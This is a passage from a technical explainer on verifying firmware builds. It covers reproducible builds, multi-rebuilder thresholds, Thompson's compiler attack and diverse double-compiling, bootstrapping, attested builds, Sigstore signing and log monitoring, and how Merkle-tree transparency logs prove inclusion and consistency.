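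Another entry, for a set of basic command-line tools written in Rust, says that profile-guided optimisation "needs broader discussion". With this technique, the build runs the program, measures which parts run most and compiles those parts for speed. The measurements, and therefore the machine code, can change from build to build. To get identical builds, developers would have to give up some speed or store one set of measurements with the source and reuse it.

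The exceptions for the kernel, the compiler and the linker are few but important, because a kernel controls everything that runs on it and a compiler affects every program it compiles.

Debian's comparison also leaves out the separate packages that hold debugging data, which can make failures puzzling, as Gevers acknowledged. The linker writes into each program an identifier that depends on the whole build, including debugging data. Packaging tools then move that data to a separate package. If only the debugging data differs, the main package shows a changed identifier, but the rebuilder didn't compare the package containing the data that caused the change.

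### Requiring several rebuilders to agree

Published rebuild results help only people who look them up before installing. repro-threshold, which kpcyrd released in November 2025, automates this check. It sits between apt, Debian's package installer, and the download server. For every package, it asks the user's chosen rebuilders for signed statements and allows the installation only if enough of them have reproduced that exact file. *repro-threshold v0.1.0 released* (kpcyrd, 2025) states the rule as "at least X of my N trusted rebuilders". A demonstration in June 2026 used two rebuilders and refused to install a package unless all the packages it depended on were also reproducible.

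How much this helps depends on how likely the rebuilders are to fail together. Suppose a user requires three confirmations out of five, and an attacker has compromised each rebuilder with probability 1%, independently of the others. A malicious package gets through if three or more of them vouch for it, and the chance that at least three are compromised is

10 × 0.01³ × 0.99² + 5 × 0.01⁴ × 0.99 + 0.01⁵ ≈ 0.0000099

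or about 1 in 100,000, compared with 1 in 100 for a user who trusts a single rebuilder. The factors 10 and 5 count the ways to choose three or four rebuilders out of five. Asking for all five would cut the risk to 1 in 10 billion, but then one rebuilder that is offline or behind with its queue blocks the update. If each has a 5% chance of being unavailable, a five-of-five rule holds up about 23% of genuine updates, and a three-of-five rule about 0.1%.

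The figure of 1 in 100,000 assumes that the five rebuilders are corrupted independently. If there is also a 1 in 1,000 chance that a single fault corrupts all five at once, the total risk is slightly over 1 in 1,000, about a hundred times higher, and adding more rebuilders of the same kind barely changes it. Such a fault is plausible because Debian's rebuilders run the same software with the same backend, take their old packages from the same archive and compile with the same compiler binary. Some may also rent machines from the same hosting company. Levsen counted only five or six instances for Debian, about five for Arch Linux and one for Fedora, so a Debian user who wants five rebuilders has to use nearly all of them. In his slides, Levsen encourages other people to set up instances by asking whether they really want to put all their trust in him.

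According to its Debian package description, *repro-threshold* is very experimental and assumes that no group of rebuilders large enough to meet the threshold will collude. Users can list packages to "blindly trust", since a working Debian or Arch computer still needs some that nobody can reproduce. The chosen rebuilders also learn which packages the user is interested in. But the check is added to apt's usual protections, so if it fails completely, the user is no worse off than with apt alone.

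A firmware updater could apply the same rule if it held the rebuilders' public keys. The device maker would first have to let outsiders rebuild the image, and would also have to decide who chooses the rebuilders. If the maker chooses all five, a government order to the maker might also cover their selection.

### When the file changes after the build

Rebuilders compare their result with the file that reaches users, which a distributor may have altered. The messaging app Signal publishes its source code and a script that compares a user's copy with a fresh build. For Android phones, Google's Play Store generates the installation files from a bundle that the developer uploads. In October 2025 Reproducible Builds passed on a report from Signal developer Greyson Parrelli that the Play Store had started adding attributes to some of the files that describe languages and resources. This made the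 comparison fail, although nothing was wrong with Signal's source or build.

Signal's script already ignored expected differences such as the signature, where it could skip a whole file. The altered resource files contain real parts of the app, so the script would have to distinguish harmless changes inside them from harmful ones. Parrelli had hesitated to write this because it would complicate a script that anyone can currently read, but he saw no other reasonable option. Stripping signatures from firmware carries the same danger. Device makers could face the same problem if a reseller or telephone company customises the image before the device reaches the customer.

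Some researchers would accept such differences if a tool can classify them. According to *Understanding Build Reproducibility in the F-Droid Ecosystem* (Nanni, Malka and colleagues, 2026), Pöll and Roland studied firmware images from Android's open-source code and concluded that requiring identical bytes was too strict. They proposed "accountable builds", which permit certain legitimate deviations.

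A similar approach for Python packages shows how much the match rate depends on how differences are classified. Reproducible Builds quotes results from Jens Dietrich and colleagues, who studied 12,180 popular releases. Rebuilds by two automatic tools matched the published files exactly in 15.4% and 19.1% of cases. The researchers then wrote rules that treat files as equivalent if they differ only in ways the rules can explain. Under these rules, 60.2% and 78.9% of the rebuilds from equivalent source matched. That makes many more packages checkable, but the user has to trust the rules, which an exact comparison doesn't require.

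### Rebuilding a release years later

A device may run the same firmware for ten years, and someone investigating it then may want to rebuild an old release. Nanni and colleagues tested whether old releases can still be reproduced, using F-Droid, an app store that compiles open-source Android apps itself. They took 18,904 app versions that were published between September 2018 and February 2026 and that F-Droid had once confirmed as reproducible. They rebuilt 15,831 of them (83.7%), and 94% of those rebuilds were still identical to the original, or roughly 79% of the whole sample.

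In 76% of the failed rebuilds, a library or other component that the build downloads was missing, and in another 10% the app's own source code was gone. Older versions were more likely to fail, but among the builds that finished, age made little difference to whether the bytes matched. Some mismatches occurred because the build picked a different version of a library, and others because it used a different version of the Java compiler.

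These numbers make ordinary practice look better than it is. The sample leaves out 16,263 versions that F-Droid's checks had marked as not reproducible and another 44,967 that had no result. The researchers also went to more trouble than a typical user would. F-Droid had not recorded which Debian release it used for each app, so they inferred it from the publication date, recreated four generations of the build system and repaired old software that no longer accepted current data.

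Nix, a package manager that fixes and records every input of a build, does much better. Nanni and colleagues cite an earlier study in which more than 99% of old Nix packages could still be built. Firmware makers can get a similar benefit by archiving every downloaded component along with the source and having rebuilders check a release while its inputs still exist.

Rebuilders also need to start from the source that reviewers read. In 2024 an engineer found a backdoor in xz, a compression library that most Linux distributions use. A maintainer who had spent years gaining the project's trust had inserted it, and part of the malicious code was in the release archive but not in the public repository. A rebuild from the archive would have reproduced the backdoor, but one from the repository would not have. In a paper that Reproducible Builds featured in October 2025, Julien Malka examined how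 bit-for-bit comparison could have helped to detect the attack.

### Thompson's attack on the compiler

Rebuilders normally have to use the same compiler as the original build. If that compiler is malicious, every rebuilder will produce the same malicious file, and a rule that requires five out of five confirmations will let it through.

In his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Ken Thompson, a co-creator of the Unix operating system, explained how such a compiler could hide. The attack relies on programmers usually writing a C compiler in C and compiling each new version with the previous one. Thompson first added a rule to the compiler's source code that made the compiler insert a backdoor into the Unix login program. The backdoor accepted a password known to the attacker. Anyone reading the compiler's source would have seen this rule, so Thompson added a second one that made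 the compiler, when compiling its own source, insert both rules into the resulting compiler.

Thompson could then compile this source once, install the resulting program as the official compiler and delete both rules from the source. The source of the compiler and the source of the login program would then both be clean, so reviewing them would not reveal the backdoor. But whenever someone compiled the clean compiler source with the installed compiler, the new compiler would contain both rules again and put the backdoor into every login program it compiled.

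The same method would work against firmware. A compiler could recognise the function that checks signatures in a boot loader and make it accept one extra key. Coreboot compiles its own toolchain from pinned sources, but an existing compiler on the developer's computer has to compile that toolchain first, so the attack is still possible.

Rebuilding a compiler from its own source doesn't rule out a backdoor either. Andrew Ayer's Source Spotter service, started in 2025, checks that the published Go compilers match their source, which makes it much harder to slip a backdoor into one download. But a compiler with Thompson's rules also reproduces itself exactly from clean source, so an investigator needs something from outside that chain of compilers to detect the backdoor.

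### Diverse double-compiling

David A. Wheeler worked out such a test and formally proved it in his 2009 doctoral dissertation. It is called diverse double-compiling because it compiles the source of the suspect compiler twice, starting with an unrelated compiler. Let C(c, s) be the file that compiler c produces from source s. Let a be the suspect compiler, s its published source, and t another compiler that can translate s. In the simplest case, where a was compiled from s by an earlier copy of itself, the test goes like this.

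1. Compute C(a, s) and check that it equals a. This confirms that the build is repeatable, and an infected compiler will pass.
2. Compute x = C(t, s).
3. Compute y = C(x, s).
4. Compare y with a, byte for byte.

A single compilation is not enough, because t chooses different machine instructions for the same source and x will look nothing like a. But if a is honest, x and a are translations of the same program and should produce the same output from the same input. When both compile s, the results must therefore be identical, and y equals a. If a contains Thompson's rules, x won't, because t doesn't add them, so y is clean and differs from a.

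The test can work even if the compiler t has flaws or contains malicious code. It misses the attack only if t also recognises s and inserts the rules that make y identical to the infected a. An attacker would have to prepare both compilers, and investigators can repeat the test with a third one from another company, or one older than the suspect compiler. Wheeler applied the method to the GNU C compiler, using an Intel compiler as t.

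A match is strong evidence, but a mismatch needs investigation, just as it does for packages. Wheeler's first trial, on a small compiler called tcc, produced different files because of harmless faults in tcc, one of which left stray bytes in stored constants. The compiler under test must also be reproducible, so Debian's exceptions for GCC weaken this check as well. The method doesn't work if outsiders can't get the compiler's source, as with a chip vendor's private compiler.

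In a simpler variant of the idea, firmware developers can compile coreboot's pinned toolchain with GCC on one computer and with Clang on another, then build the same firmware image with each resulting toolchain. If the images match, neither starting compiler has passed on an attack, unless both contain the same one.

### Starting from a few hundred bytes

Diverse double-compiling tests an existing compiler against a second compiler, which is also a large program that nobody has read in full. The bootstrappable builds movement aims to do without any large starting binary. Its developers begin with a program so small that a person can check every byte by hand. They use it to build a slightly more capable tool, then use that tool to build the next, until they have a modern compiler.

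One such starting program, or seed, is hex0. It reads a text file of hexadecimal digit pairs and comments, ignores the comments and writes out the bytes that the pairs represent. Its own source is written in this format, so an auditor can check each pair against the processor manual and confirm that the program does nothing else. With hex0, developers can build a version that supports labels, then an assembler, then a compiler for a small part of C. That compiler builds GNU Mes, which contains a more complete C compiler. Mes can build tcc, and tcc can build an early version of GCC.

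In 2023, the developers of GNU Guix, a Linux distribution, announced that they could build their packages from a 357-byte seed, although a much larger prebuilt program still ran the build steps. The August 2025 report from Reproducible Builds covers live-bootstrap, another project that automates this kind of step-by-step build.

Recent versions of GCC are written in C++ and need a capable C++ compiler, so the later links of the chain have to include old versions written in C. Janneke Nieuwenhuizen, who develops Mes, noted in October 2025 that the current chain still uses "ancient" software such as GCC 2.95.3 and version 2.2.5 of the GNU C library. Reviewers can read all this source, and they need to, since a backdoor in an old compiler's source could spread down the chain. The chain also has many steps, and each one takes time to maintain. A firmware project has much less work to do if it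 builds its toolchain on a distribution that has already done this.

A seed also runs on a computer whose processor, operating system or firmware could tamper with a file while a compiler is reading it, much as SUNSPOT did. This makes verifying firmware circular, because the machine that verifies the new firmware depends on older firmware that may not have had the same scrutiny. Rebuilders can't remove this dependence, but they can use different kinds of machines. If the toolchain is deterministic, the same image built on an Intel server and on an Arm board, under different operating systems, should still have the same digest. An attacker would then have to corrupt two unrelated machines in the same way, a protection that five rebuilders on identical rented servers don't provide.

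### Builds attested by secure hardware

All these checks require outsiders to have the source code. Many firmware makers won't publish theirs, and some have promised a chip supplier to keep it secret. An attested build is a partial substitute. The maker builds the firmware inside a trusted execution environment, an area the processor isolates from the rest of the computer, including the operating system and its administrators. The processor measures the code that starts in this area and signs a report about it with a key inside the chip. A verifier checks the report instead of repeating the build.

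Daniel Hugenroth and colleagues proposed attestable builds in 2025. *Kettle* (2026), which presents a later system, describes their design. The design treats both the host computer and the build process as untrusted, the latter because build scripts run a great deal of other people's code. The enclave client, a small program inside the protected area, first records the digest of the source repository. It then starts the build in an inner sandbox from which the build scripts cannot reach the client. When the build ends, the client records the digest of the result, and the hardware signs the evidence.

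The client must record the source digest before the build runs. Otherwise, a malicious script might change the source and have the altered version recorded as the original. SUNSPOT would also have had more trouble here, because a program outside the protected area cannot read the compiler's memory or swap its source files. If the intruders had put SUNSPOT into the build image, though, the report would have contained a valid measurement of a bad image, so a verifier has to know what the measured image contains.

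Hugenroth and colleagues reported that attested builds had a 42-second start-up delay and took about 14% longer. They built projects as complex as the Clang compiler without changing the source or build scripts, which is an advantage over reproducible builds. An attested build does not have to produce the same bytes each time, because the evidence covers one particular run.

*Attestable Audit* (2026) applies the idea to private source. The builder receives source code S and a build configuration, both secret. It computes their digests, h_S and h_Conf, runs the build and measures the result, m_B. The hardware then signs a report over

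H(h_S, h_Conf, m_B)

The maker publishes the three values and the report but keeps the source and the configuration private. The report certifies that building the source with digest h_S, under some configuration with digest h_Conf, gives an artifact with measurement m_B. In that system the artifact is also private and goes only to the machines that will run it. A firmware maker has to deliver the image to customers anyway, so any of them could hash it and compare the result with m_B.

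The digest of a source file that nobody else has seen proves little, because a maker who put a backdoor into S would still get a valid report. It becomes useful when an outside auditor reads S under a confidentiality agreement, computes h_S independently and publishes the digest with an opinion on the source. Customers can then connect that opinion to the firmware they received. They have to trust the auditor and can't repeat the audit, but the maker can no longer show the auditor one version and build another.

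Anyone relying on the report also has to trust the processor's maker, because whoever holds the keys behind the hardware's signature can forge a report for any build, and has to trust the chip's design to protect those keys. In October 2025 researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that could extract such keys from recent Intel and AMD systems using a cheap device attached to a server's memory. This matters particularly if the firmware maker runs the build on its own servers, since it then has physical access to the hardware meant to stop it from cheating. Building on a cloud company's machines makes cheating harder, unless the two companies collude.

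The remaining dependency is the builder program. *Attestable Audit* requires it to be open source and reproducible, or at least to have published binaries. Kettle's developers make every release of their builder reproducible with a deterministic toolchain, and they assemble the image that runs in the protected area from a published recipe. Outsiders can therefore check the builder by rebuilding it and comparing the results, and hardware attestation covers everything it builds. This means only the open builder has to be reproducible, rather than every closed firmware image.

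Kenichiro Muto and Kuniyasu Suzaki argue that evidence from the build is useful even when rebuilding is possible, because rebuilders may repeat a build that used the wrong tools. Muto and Suzaki's system records which files a build actually opened so that a verifier can spot an unexpected compiler or input.

Another option is to replace trust in the hardware with a mathematical proof. *Verifiable Provenance of Software Artifacts with Zero-Knowledge Compilation* (2026) describes a proof that a specific compiler turned a given source into a particular binary. Anyone can check the proof without running the compiler again, and a zero-knowledge proof can keep the source secret. But producing a proof takes far more computation than compiling the program, and doing so for large firmware is still a research problem. The proof would also show only that the named compiler ran correctly, so the output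 of a compiler containing Thompson's rules would still pass.

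## Signing with Sigstore

Rebuilders and attested builders publish their findings as signed statements, and anyone who steals the signing key can forge them. Sigstore lets people sign files without keeping a private key. The signer proves control of an ordinary online account, receives a certificate that lasts ten minutes, and leaves a public record of the signature. Sigstore has run a free public service since early 2021, although at first its maintainers sometimes had to reset the data.

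### Keys that owners lose and users ignore

In traditional signing, a developer has to keep a private key safe for years. The key may be stolen or lost, and if it is lost, every user has to switch to a new one and needs some reason to believe it is genuine. *Establishing Provenance Before Coding* (2024) calls linking a public key to an identity a difficult problem, since anyone can create a key and attach any name to it.

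Many users never check signatures. According to *Signing and Attestations Across Package Registries* (Nesbitt, 2026), the guide for RubyGems, the Ruby package registry, describes its old signing scheme as rarely used. The installer checks those signatures only if the user passes a special option. PyPI, the Python registry, stopped accepting signatures from PGP, an older signing tool, in May 2023.

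Sigstore starts from the observation that most developers already have an account that people recognise, but few have a signing key.

### One signature from start to finish

Suppose a company called Acme keeps the source of its router firmware on GitHub, which can host and build code. A file called a workflow contains the instructions for the release build. After the build job produces the image m, it runs Cosign, Sigstore's command-line tool.

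1. Cosign creates a new key pair in memory. The private key never reaches the disk or Sigstore's servers.
2. Cosign obtains an identity token, a short-lived signed statement of who is asking. A person gets one by logging in with Google, Microsoft or GitHub. A build job gets one from GitHub automatically, and it names the repository, the workflow file, the branch and the commit (the exact version of the source).
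3. Cosign sends the token and the public key to Fulcio, Sigstore's certificate authority. It also signs the account name in the token with the new private key and sends that signature. As Sigstore's *Certificate Issuing Overview* explains, Fulcio checks the token against the public keys of the service that issued it, then uses the signed name to confirm that the requester holds the private key.
4. Fulcio issues a certificate, its signed statement that this public key belongs to this identity. Before handing it over, Fulcio enters it in a public log of certificates and embeds the log's signed promise of inclusion. Sigstore's *Fulcio* gives the certificate's lifetime as 10 minutes.
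5. Cosign signs the digest SHA-256(m) and discards the private key.
6. Cosign sends the digest, the signature and the certificate to Rekor, Sigstore's public log of signatures. Rekor adds an entry and returns an inclusion proof, a short list of hashes showing that the entry is in the log.
7. Cosign writes the signature, certificate, log entry and proof into one small file, the bundle, which Acme publishes next to the firmware.

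The certificate expires long before most customers download the firmware, so the bundle also has to contain a trusted timestamp t. If the certificate became valid at time t₀, the verifier checks that

t₀ ≤ t ≤ t₀ + 10 minutes

An intruder who reaches Acme's build machine the next day finds no key to steal, so Acme doesn't need to replace one. However, signing depends on an outside service. Sigstore promises 99.5% availability for *Rekor*, which allows about 44 hours of downtime a year. An outage can delay a release, but customers can still verify earlier releases from their bundles.

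### Which identity to accept

Anyone with a supported account can get a certificate from Fulcio, so an attacker can sign malicious firmware under their own name. The verifier therefore needs a policy specifying which identity may sign and which issuer must vouch for it. For Acme, the issuer would be GitHub's token service for build jobs, and the identity would be the workflow file release.yml on the main branch of Acme's firmware repository. Sigstore's *OIDC Usage in Fulcio* gives the exact form of these strings. Accepting any workflow in the repository would also allow files signed by a test job, and accepting any branch would let a developer sign unreviewed code.

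With the policy set, verification goes as follows.

1. Check that Fulcio signed the certificate and that it contains the certificate log's promise.
2. Compare the issuer and identity in the certificate with the policy.
3. Compute the digest of the downloaded file and check the signature with the certificate's public key.
4. Check the proof that the entry is in Rekor, and that the entry contains this same digest, signature and key.
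5. Check that the timestamp falls within the certificate's ten minutes.

Debian's *CVE-2026-22703* describes a fault in Cosign before versions 2.6.2 and 3.0.4 that let a crafted bundle pass verification even though its Rekor entry referred to a different file. An attacker who had taken over Acme's identity could have used this to sign malware and attach an unrelated log entry, so Acme would not have found the malware's signature in the log.

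An identity can also pass to someone else, who may be able to register a repository name that a project gives up. npm, the JavaScript registry, lets a project name a build workflow that may publish for it. The report SlugFest showed that npm had tied this permission to the repository's name instead of its permanent number. A Sigstore policy that compares only names has a similar weakness, so a firmware maker that renames or abandons a repository has to tell its customers to change their policies.

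The verifier also needs public keys for Fulcio, Rekor and the other services. Sigstore publishes them through The Update Framework (TUF), a system for distributing updates securely. Five keyholders from different companies and universities control this process. According to Sigstore's *Security model*, an attacker who breaks into the signer's account, the login service or Fulcio itself can get certificates in the signer's name. Verifiers must refuse certificates missing from the certificate log, so the attack leaves a public record, but someone has to monitor the log to detect it.

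### Rekor v2 and its changed rollout

Sigstore's *Rekor v2 GA* announced a redesigned log in October 2025. The new log stores entries as static files called tiles, which are cheaper to serve than a live database. Several changes affect signing and verification programs.

| | Rekor v1 | Rekor v2 |
|---|---|---|
| Address | One permanent address | A new address for each shard, a separate log that the operators later freeze and replace |
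| Time of signing | Rekor returns a signed timestamp with each entry | The signer gets one from a separate timestamp authority |
| Search | A limited search index | None; clients read the tiles themselves |
| Types of entry | Many | Two, one for files and one for signed statements |
| Signed statements | Storage available but deprecated | No storage; publishers keep statements with their files |

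Signing programs should read a shard's address from the configuration file that Sigstore distributes through TUF rather than hard-coding it, because the shard will eventually stop accepting entries. The separate timestamp modestly improves security, since the log's operator no longer supplies the time that verifiers check the certificate against. Rekor v2 takes a few seconds to respond because it processes entries in batches.

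A later change lets Cosign send only the digest of a signed statement to Rekor v2, so large statements never leave the signer's network. The log then proves that a statement existed without revealing its text, but nobody can recover the statement from Rekor if the publisher loses it.

The October announcement said that Sigstore would switch ordinary users to Rekor v2 once they had time to upgrade. Sigstore has since dropped that plan, and its public service will keep v1 as the default "for the foreseeable future". Moving to v2 breaks some older clients, and so will the coming move to quantum-resistant signatures, so the maintainers may prefer to disrupt users only once. For now, most signatures go into v1, whose code Sigstore describes as in maintenance mode. Rekor v2 is available to anyone who chooses it, and the current Cosign, Go, Java, JavaScript, Python and Rust clients can verify its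 entries.

### Watching for signatures that nobody made

A signature made with a stolen identity is valid, and only the identity's owner can easily tell that it is unauthorized. Acme knows when it released firmware, so if Rekor lists a signature from Acme's release workflow on a day without a release, Acme can tell that someone else has used the workflow.

Sigstore's program for monitoring its transparency log is rekor-monitor, which the security company Trail of Bits has been preparing for general use. It checks that the log's existing entries have not changed, then searches new ones for the identities its user has listed. Trail of Bits' *Catching malicious package releases using a transparency log* warns that the log loses much of its value if nobody reads it. Any project with a GitHub repository can run the monitor as a scheduled job. As a next step, Trail of Bits suggested a hosted service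 that would alert subscribers.

Reading the log is difficult because Rekor mixes everyone's signatures together. The developers of NVIDIA's AICR, a command-line tool that produces tested configurations for clusters of GPU servers, wanted to find any signature made under their release identity that did not belong to a release. According to NVIDIA's *Rekor v2 Signing*, Rekor v1 cannot search for the kind of identity a build job has, so they had to read every entry. They found that the scan ran about 50 times slower than the log grew. Rekor v2 delivers entries in blocks of 256, which made scanning about a hundred times faster, and a single worker can now keep up.

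NVIDIA therefore logs signatures for AICR's releases in Rekor v2 by default. However, AICR's verification tool also accepts v1 entries, because older releases are logged there. An attacker who took over the release identity could apparently log a malicious signature in v1, where NVIDIA cannot scan fast enough to find it. NVIDIA could close this gap by rejecting v1 entries dated after the switch to v2. It could also watch Fulcio's certificate log, where a certificate for the identity has to appear whichever version of Rekor the attacker uses.

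### A valid signature on a bad build

In December 2024, attackers compromised Ultralytics, a Python package for image recognition, and published malicious releases through the project's own release workflow. These releases had valid Sigstore attestations, which are signed statements about a file. The attackers then used a stolen access token to upload a second batch, which had no attestations. An installer that required an attestation from the right workflow would have rejected the second batch but accepted the first.

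Sigstore would not have stopped SUNSPOT either, because SolarWinds' own build server would have signed and logged the infected file. Monitoring the log would not have revealed the attack, since the entry would have matched a real SolarWinds release.

The source information in a Sigstore signature depends on who signs. If an engineer signs with an email identity, the bundle doesn't identify the source. When a GitHub job signs, Fulcio copies the commit from the job's identity token into the certificate, which shows the commit the job started from. But the job may have downloaded other code or signed a file that it did not build.

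Provenance is meant to fill this gap. The common format is SLSA build provenance, named after a framework that grades how well a build resists tampering. It is a statement that a signer can pass through the same Sigstore steps as a file. In simplified form, Acme's might contain:

```
File:      router-fw-2.1.bin
Digest:    sha256:9f2c...e1
Source:    acme/router-fw
Commit:    4b82...5d
Workflow:  release.yml
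Builder:   GitHub-hosted machine
```

Not every attestation contains this much. Nesbitt found that PyPI's usual attestation records which approved publisher uploaded a file, and that the attestation for a recent release of pip, Python's package installer, had no build provenance. npm supplies both kinds for packages published with provenance. Firmware customers should therefore check both that a signature exists and which statement the maker signed.

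Witness, a related free tool, produces such records by wrapping the build command. It records the input files, the command and the output files, signs the record, and later checks it against a signed policy that lists the build steps and the keys allowed to sign each one. Help Net Security's *Witness* (2026) points out that the project's tutorial uses one key to sign both the build record and the policy, so anyone who copied that key file could forge both.

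Provenance is also only as reliable as the system that writes it. A compromised job that writes its own statement can name any commit. If a separate part of the build service writes the statement, the commit will be correct, but a program like SUNSPOT could still swap a source file during compilation. Rebuilding detects that swap, and provenance makes rebuilding easier because it records the commit and instructions to use.

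### How well this suits firmware

Secure boot normally checks signatures with one fixed key, so the code can be small enough to fit in read-only memory. Sigstore verification needs a certificate parser, public keys for several services, and a policy. If that code is in read-only memory, mistakes in it can't be fixed.

Sigstore has had serious flaws recently. Chainguard's *No, not RSA-2048*, published on 3 December 2026, describes a flaw in how Sigstore handled public keys and timestamps together. An attacker with one stolen identity token could keep producing valid signatures indefinitely, even after the ten-minute certificate had expired. Chainguard sells software security products and found the flaw with its own scanning tool, so the article is partly an advertisement, but Sigstore's maintainers confirmed the problem by releasing fixes for Go, Rust and Python on 22 November, the day they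 received the report. These fixes cannot be installed in a boot loader stored in read-only memory.

An offline device can check the certificate, the log entry and the proof without contacting Fulcio or Rekor, because the bundle contains all three. It doesn't need a clock for the ten-minute test, which only compares two signed times. Witness can also verify a build against a signed policy on an isolated machine that has the policy, the file and the right public key.

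Key changes are the larger difficulty. A router might leave the factory with Sigstore's current public keys and spend four years in a warehouse. By then Sigstore may have opened new Rekor shards with different keys, and the router will reject genuine firmware until it receives the new keys. Sigstore's *Cosign v3 is now available* describes a trusted-root file that holds all these keys and lets a program accept new ones without being updated itself, but the device still has to receive the file safely. Petrov (2026), who set up a private Sigstore service, found it inconvenient to copy such files to every system by hand and used TUF instead. TUF's metadata expires so that an attacker cannot keep serving old keys, but a device needs a reliable clock to notice the expiry.

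The signature scheme will change as well. Sigstore uses ECDSA with SHA-256 almost everywhere, and Trail of Bits' *Building cryptographic agility into Sigstore* (2026) describes recent work to support other schemes. According to OpenSSF's *Post Quantum Cryptography in Sigstore* (2026), an ECDSA signature takes 70 to 72 bytes, while an ML-DSA-65 signature, which is designed to resist quantum computers, takes 3,309. A complete bundle has at least five signatures: Fulcio's, the certificate log's, the signer's, Rekor's and the timestamp authority's. Their total size would grow from about 350 bytes to about 16.5 kilobytes, which matters on a small controller. Sigstore's developers plan to avoid this by redesigning the system. According to Blauzvern's *Simplicity through Transparency*, the new design reduces verification data to a signed checkpoint, which is the log operator's statement of the log's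 size and contents. A maker who builds today's bundle format into a ten-year product could find the format obsolete well before the product's life ends.

A firmware maker can avoid most of these problems by leaving the device's check unchanged, so that the chip still verifies one signature against the maker's fixed key. The maker also publishes a Sigstore bundle for the same image, and the update program on the server or the customer's management system verifies the bundle before writing the image to the device. That software can receive fixes, new keys and new policies. Sigstore can also record signatures made with a permanent key, in which case the Rekor entry holds the public key instead of a Fulcio certificate. A maker could therefore log every intended use of its firmware key and watch for others.

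This arrangement protects only updates that pass through the checking software. An attacker who steals the firmware key can still write an unlogged image directly to the device's storage, unless the device itself requires a log entry.

### Signatures around the accelerator and inside it

NVIDIA already uses Sigstore close to AI hardware, to sign AICR's released program, its catalogue of configurations and the evidence from its validation runs. Signing to Rekor v2 stops with an error if there is no timestamp authority, because nobody could verify the result later, and a release fails if the v2 configuration is missing. A gap remains for ordinary users, because the tool falls back to Rekor v1 and only logs a warning if their copy of the configuration is out of date and its v2 shard has expired.

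Developers can also use Sigstore to sign AI models. According to the Sigstore blog, the project's developers worked with NVIDIA and the security company HiddenLayer on a model-signing tool that reached version 1.0 in April 2025, and NVIDIA began using Sigstore that July to sign models in NGC, its online catalogue of software and models.

All of these signatures cover programs and data that a server handles before or while it uses the accelerator. Verifying AICR's release shows that the configuration tool came from NVIDIA's release workflow, and verifying a model shows who signed the weights. Neither check covers the firmware that starts the GPU and manages its memory and power, which the chip verifies with its own keys. Driver packages, however, can contain firmware files that the driver loads into the GPU at start-up. A signature on the whole package would cover those files as delivered,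 but the operator would still need a report from the GPU to know which firmware it is running.

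## How a transparency log works

A maker that records every use of its firmware key in a public log must also convince customers that nobody edits the log afterwards, whether the maker or an outside party runs it. A transparency log lets customers use a few hashes to check that a release is in the log and that no earlier entries have been changed or removed. Engineers first used the design for web certificates.

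### Certificate Transparency

A website proves its identity to a browser with a certificate from a certificate authority, a company that browser makers trust to check who owns each site. Any authority can issue a certificate for any site, so one hacked or careless authority can help an attacker impersonate a bank. Certificate Transparency pushes authorities to publish what they issue. According to the blog agwa.name, an authority sends a draft of each certificate to several public logs, and each log returns a signed receipt that the authority puts into the finished certificate. If a browser finds too few receipts from logs it recognises, it shows an error page. Site owners can search the logs for certificates they never requested.

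Laurie, Messeri and Stradling specify version 2.0 of the Certificate Transparency protocol in *RFC 9162*. They write that the logs do not themselves stop a certificate authority from issuing a wrong certificate, but let the people it affects find out. They also note that the same mechanism could log any kind of binary data.

The receipt is only the operator's promise to add the entry. Newer logs for software require more than this promise. Valsorda's *Building a Transparent Keyserver* adds a log to a small service that looks up people's encryption keys. The service's client accepts an entry only after checking a proof that the entry is already in the log.

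### Hashing eight releases into one value

Suppose a log holds eight firmware releases, d₁ to d₈. Each entry might contain a device model, a version number and the image's digest. The operator hashes every entry, then hashes the results together in pairs until a single value remains, the root hash. This structure is a Merkle tree. If H is SHA-256 and || joins two strings of bytes, the two rules are

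leaf hash = H(0x00 || entry)

node hash = H(0x01 || left || right)

and the tree looks like this, where h₁₂ is the node above h₁ and h₂:

```
                     R8
              /              \
         h1234                h5678
         /    \               /    \
      h12      h34         h56      h78
      / \      / \         / \      / \
    h1   h2  h3   h4     h5   h6  h7   h8
    |    |   |    |      |    |   |    |
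    d1   d2  d3   d4     d5   d6  d7   d8
```

The bytes 0x00 and 0x01 distinguish leaf hashes from node hashes. Without them, an attacker could submit the 64 bytes h₁ || h₂ as an entry, and the entry's hash would equal h₁₂. Two logs with different contents would then have the same root hash.

In most logs, the number of entries is not a power of two. A log of n entries is split so that the largest power of two smaller than n goes on the left and the rest go on the right, and each part is then split the same way. In a log of seven entries, h₇ therefore pairs directly with h₅₆. The number of entries fixes the tree's shape, so the operator cannot choose how to arrange it.

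### Proving that a release is in the log

An Acme router receives the third release, d₃, and wants to know whether the log contains it. The router already has R₈ from the operator. It could download all eight entries and rebuild the tree, but it only needs the hashes that it cannot compute itself, which are h₄, h₁₂ and h₅₆₇₈. These three hashes, together with the entry's position, are the inclusion proof. The router computes

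h₃ = H(0x00 || d₃)

h₃₄ = H(0x01 || h₃ || h₄)

h₁₂₃₄ = H(0x01 || h₁₂ || h₃₄)

R₈ = H(0x01 || h₁₂₃₄ || h₅₆₇₈)

and compares the last value with the root hash it was expecting. The entry's position determines whether each supplied hash goes on the left or the right. If an attacker swaps in another image, its digest changes d₃, which changes h₃ and every line after it. To make the last line come out right anyway, the attacker would have to find two inputs with the same SHA-256 digest.

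The proof contains one hash for each level of the tree, so doubling the log adds only one hash. A log of 1,048,576 entries (2²⁰) needs a proof of 20 hashes, or 640 bytes, whereas a list of all its leaf hashes would take 32 MiB. A log of about a billion entries needs 30 hashes. Proofs this small fit easily into an update file.

The inclusion proof does not show that a release is the newest one, which Valsorda lists as a limitation of his system. An attacker can therefore offer the router an old release with a known flaw, along with a valid proof. The router needs another protection against this, such as a stored minimum version number.

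### Proving that old entries are unchanged

Suppose a customer saved the root hash R₄ when the log had four entries, and the operator now presents R₈. The customer wants to know whether the first four entries are still the same. In this case the consistency proof is a single hash, h₅₆₇₈, because R₄ is the same value as h₁₂₃₄ in the larger tree. The customer checks that

R₈ = H(0x01 || R₄ || h₅₆₇₈)

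If the operator had altered d₂ in the meantime, the left half of the new tree would no longer hash to R₄. The operator would then need a value X such that H(0x01 || R₄ || X) equals the new root, which would again require finding two inputs with the same digest.

Four entries is an easy case, since they fill exactly half of the new tree. A customer who saved R₆ needs three hashes: h₅₆, h₇₈ and h₁₂₃₄. The customer first recomputes the old root from two of them, to confirm that they are the right ones:

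R₆ = H(0x01 || h₁₂₃₄ || h₅₆)

The customer then builds the new root on the same two hashes:

h₅₆₇₈ = H(0x01 || h₅₆ || h₇₈)

R₈ = H(0x01 || h₁₂₃₄ || h₅₆₇₈)

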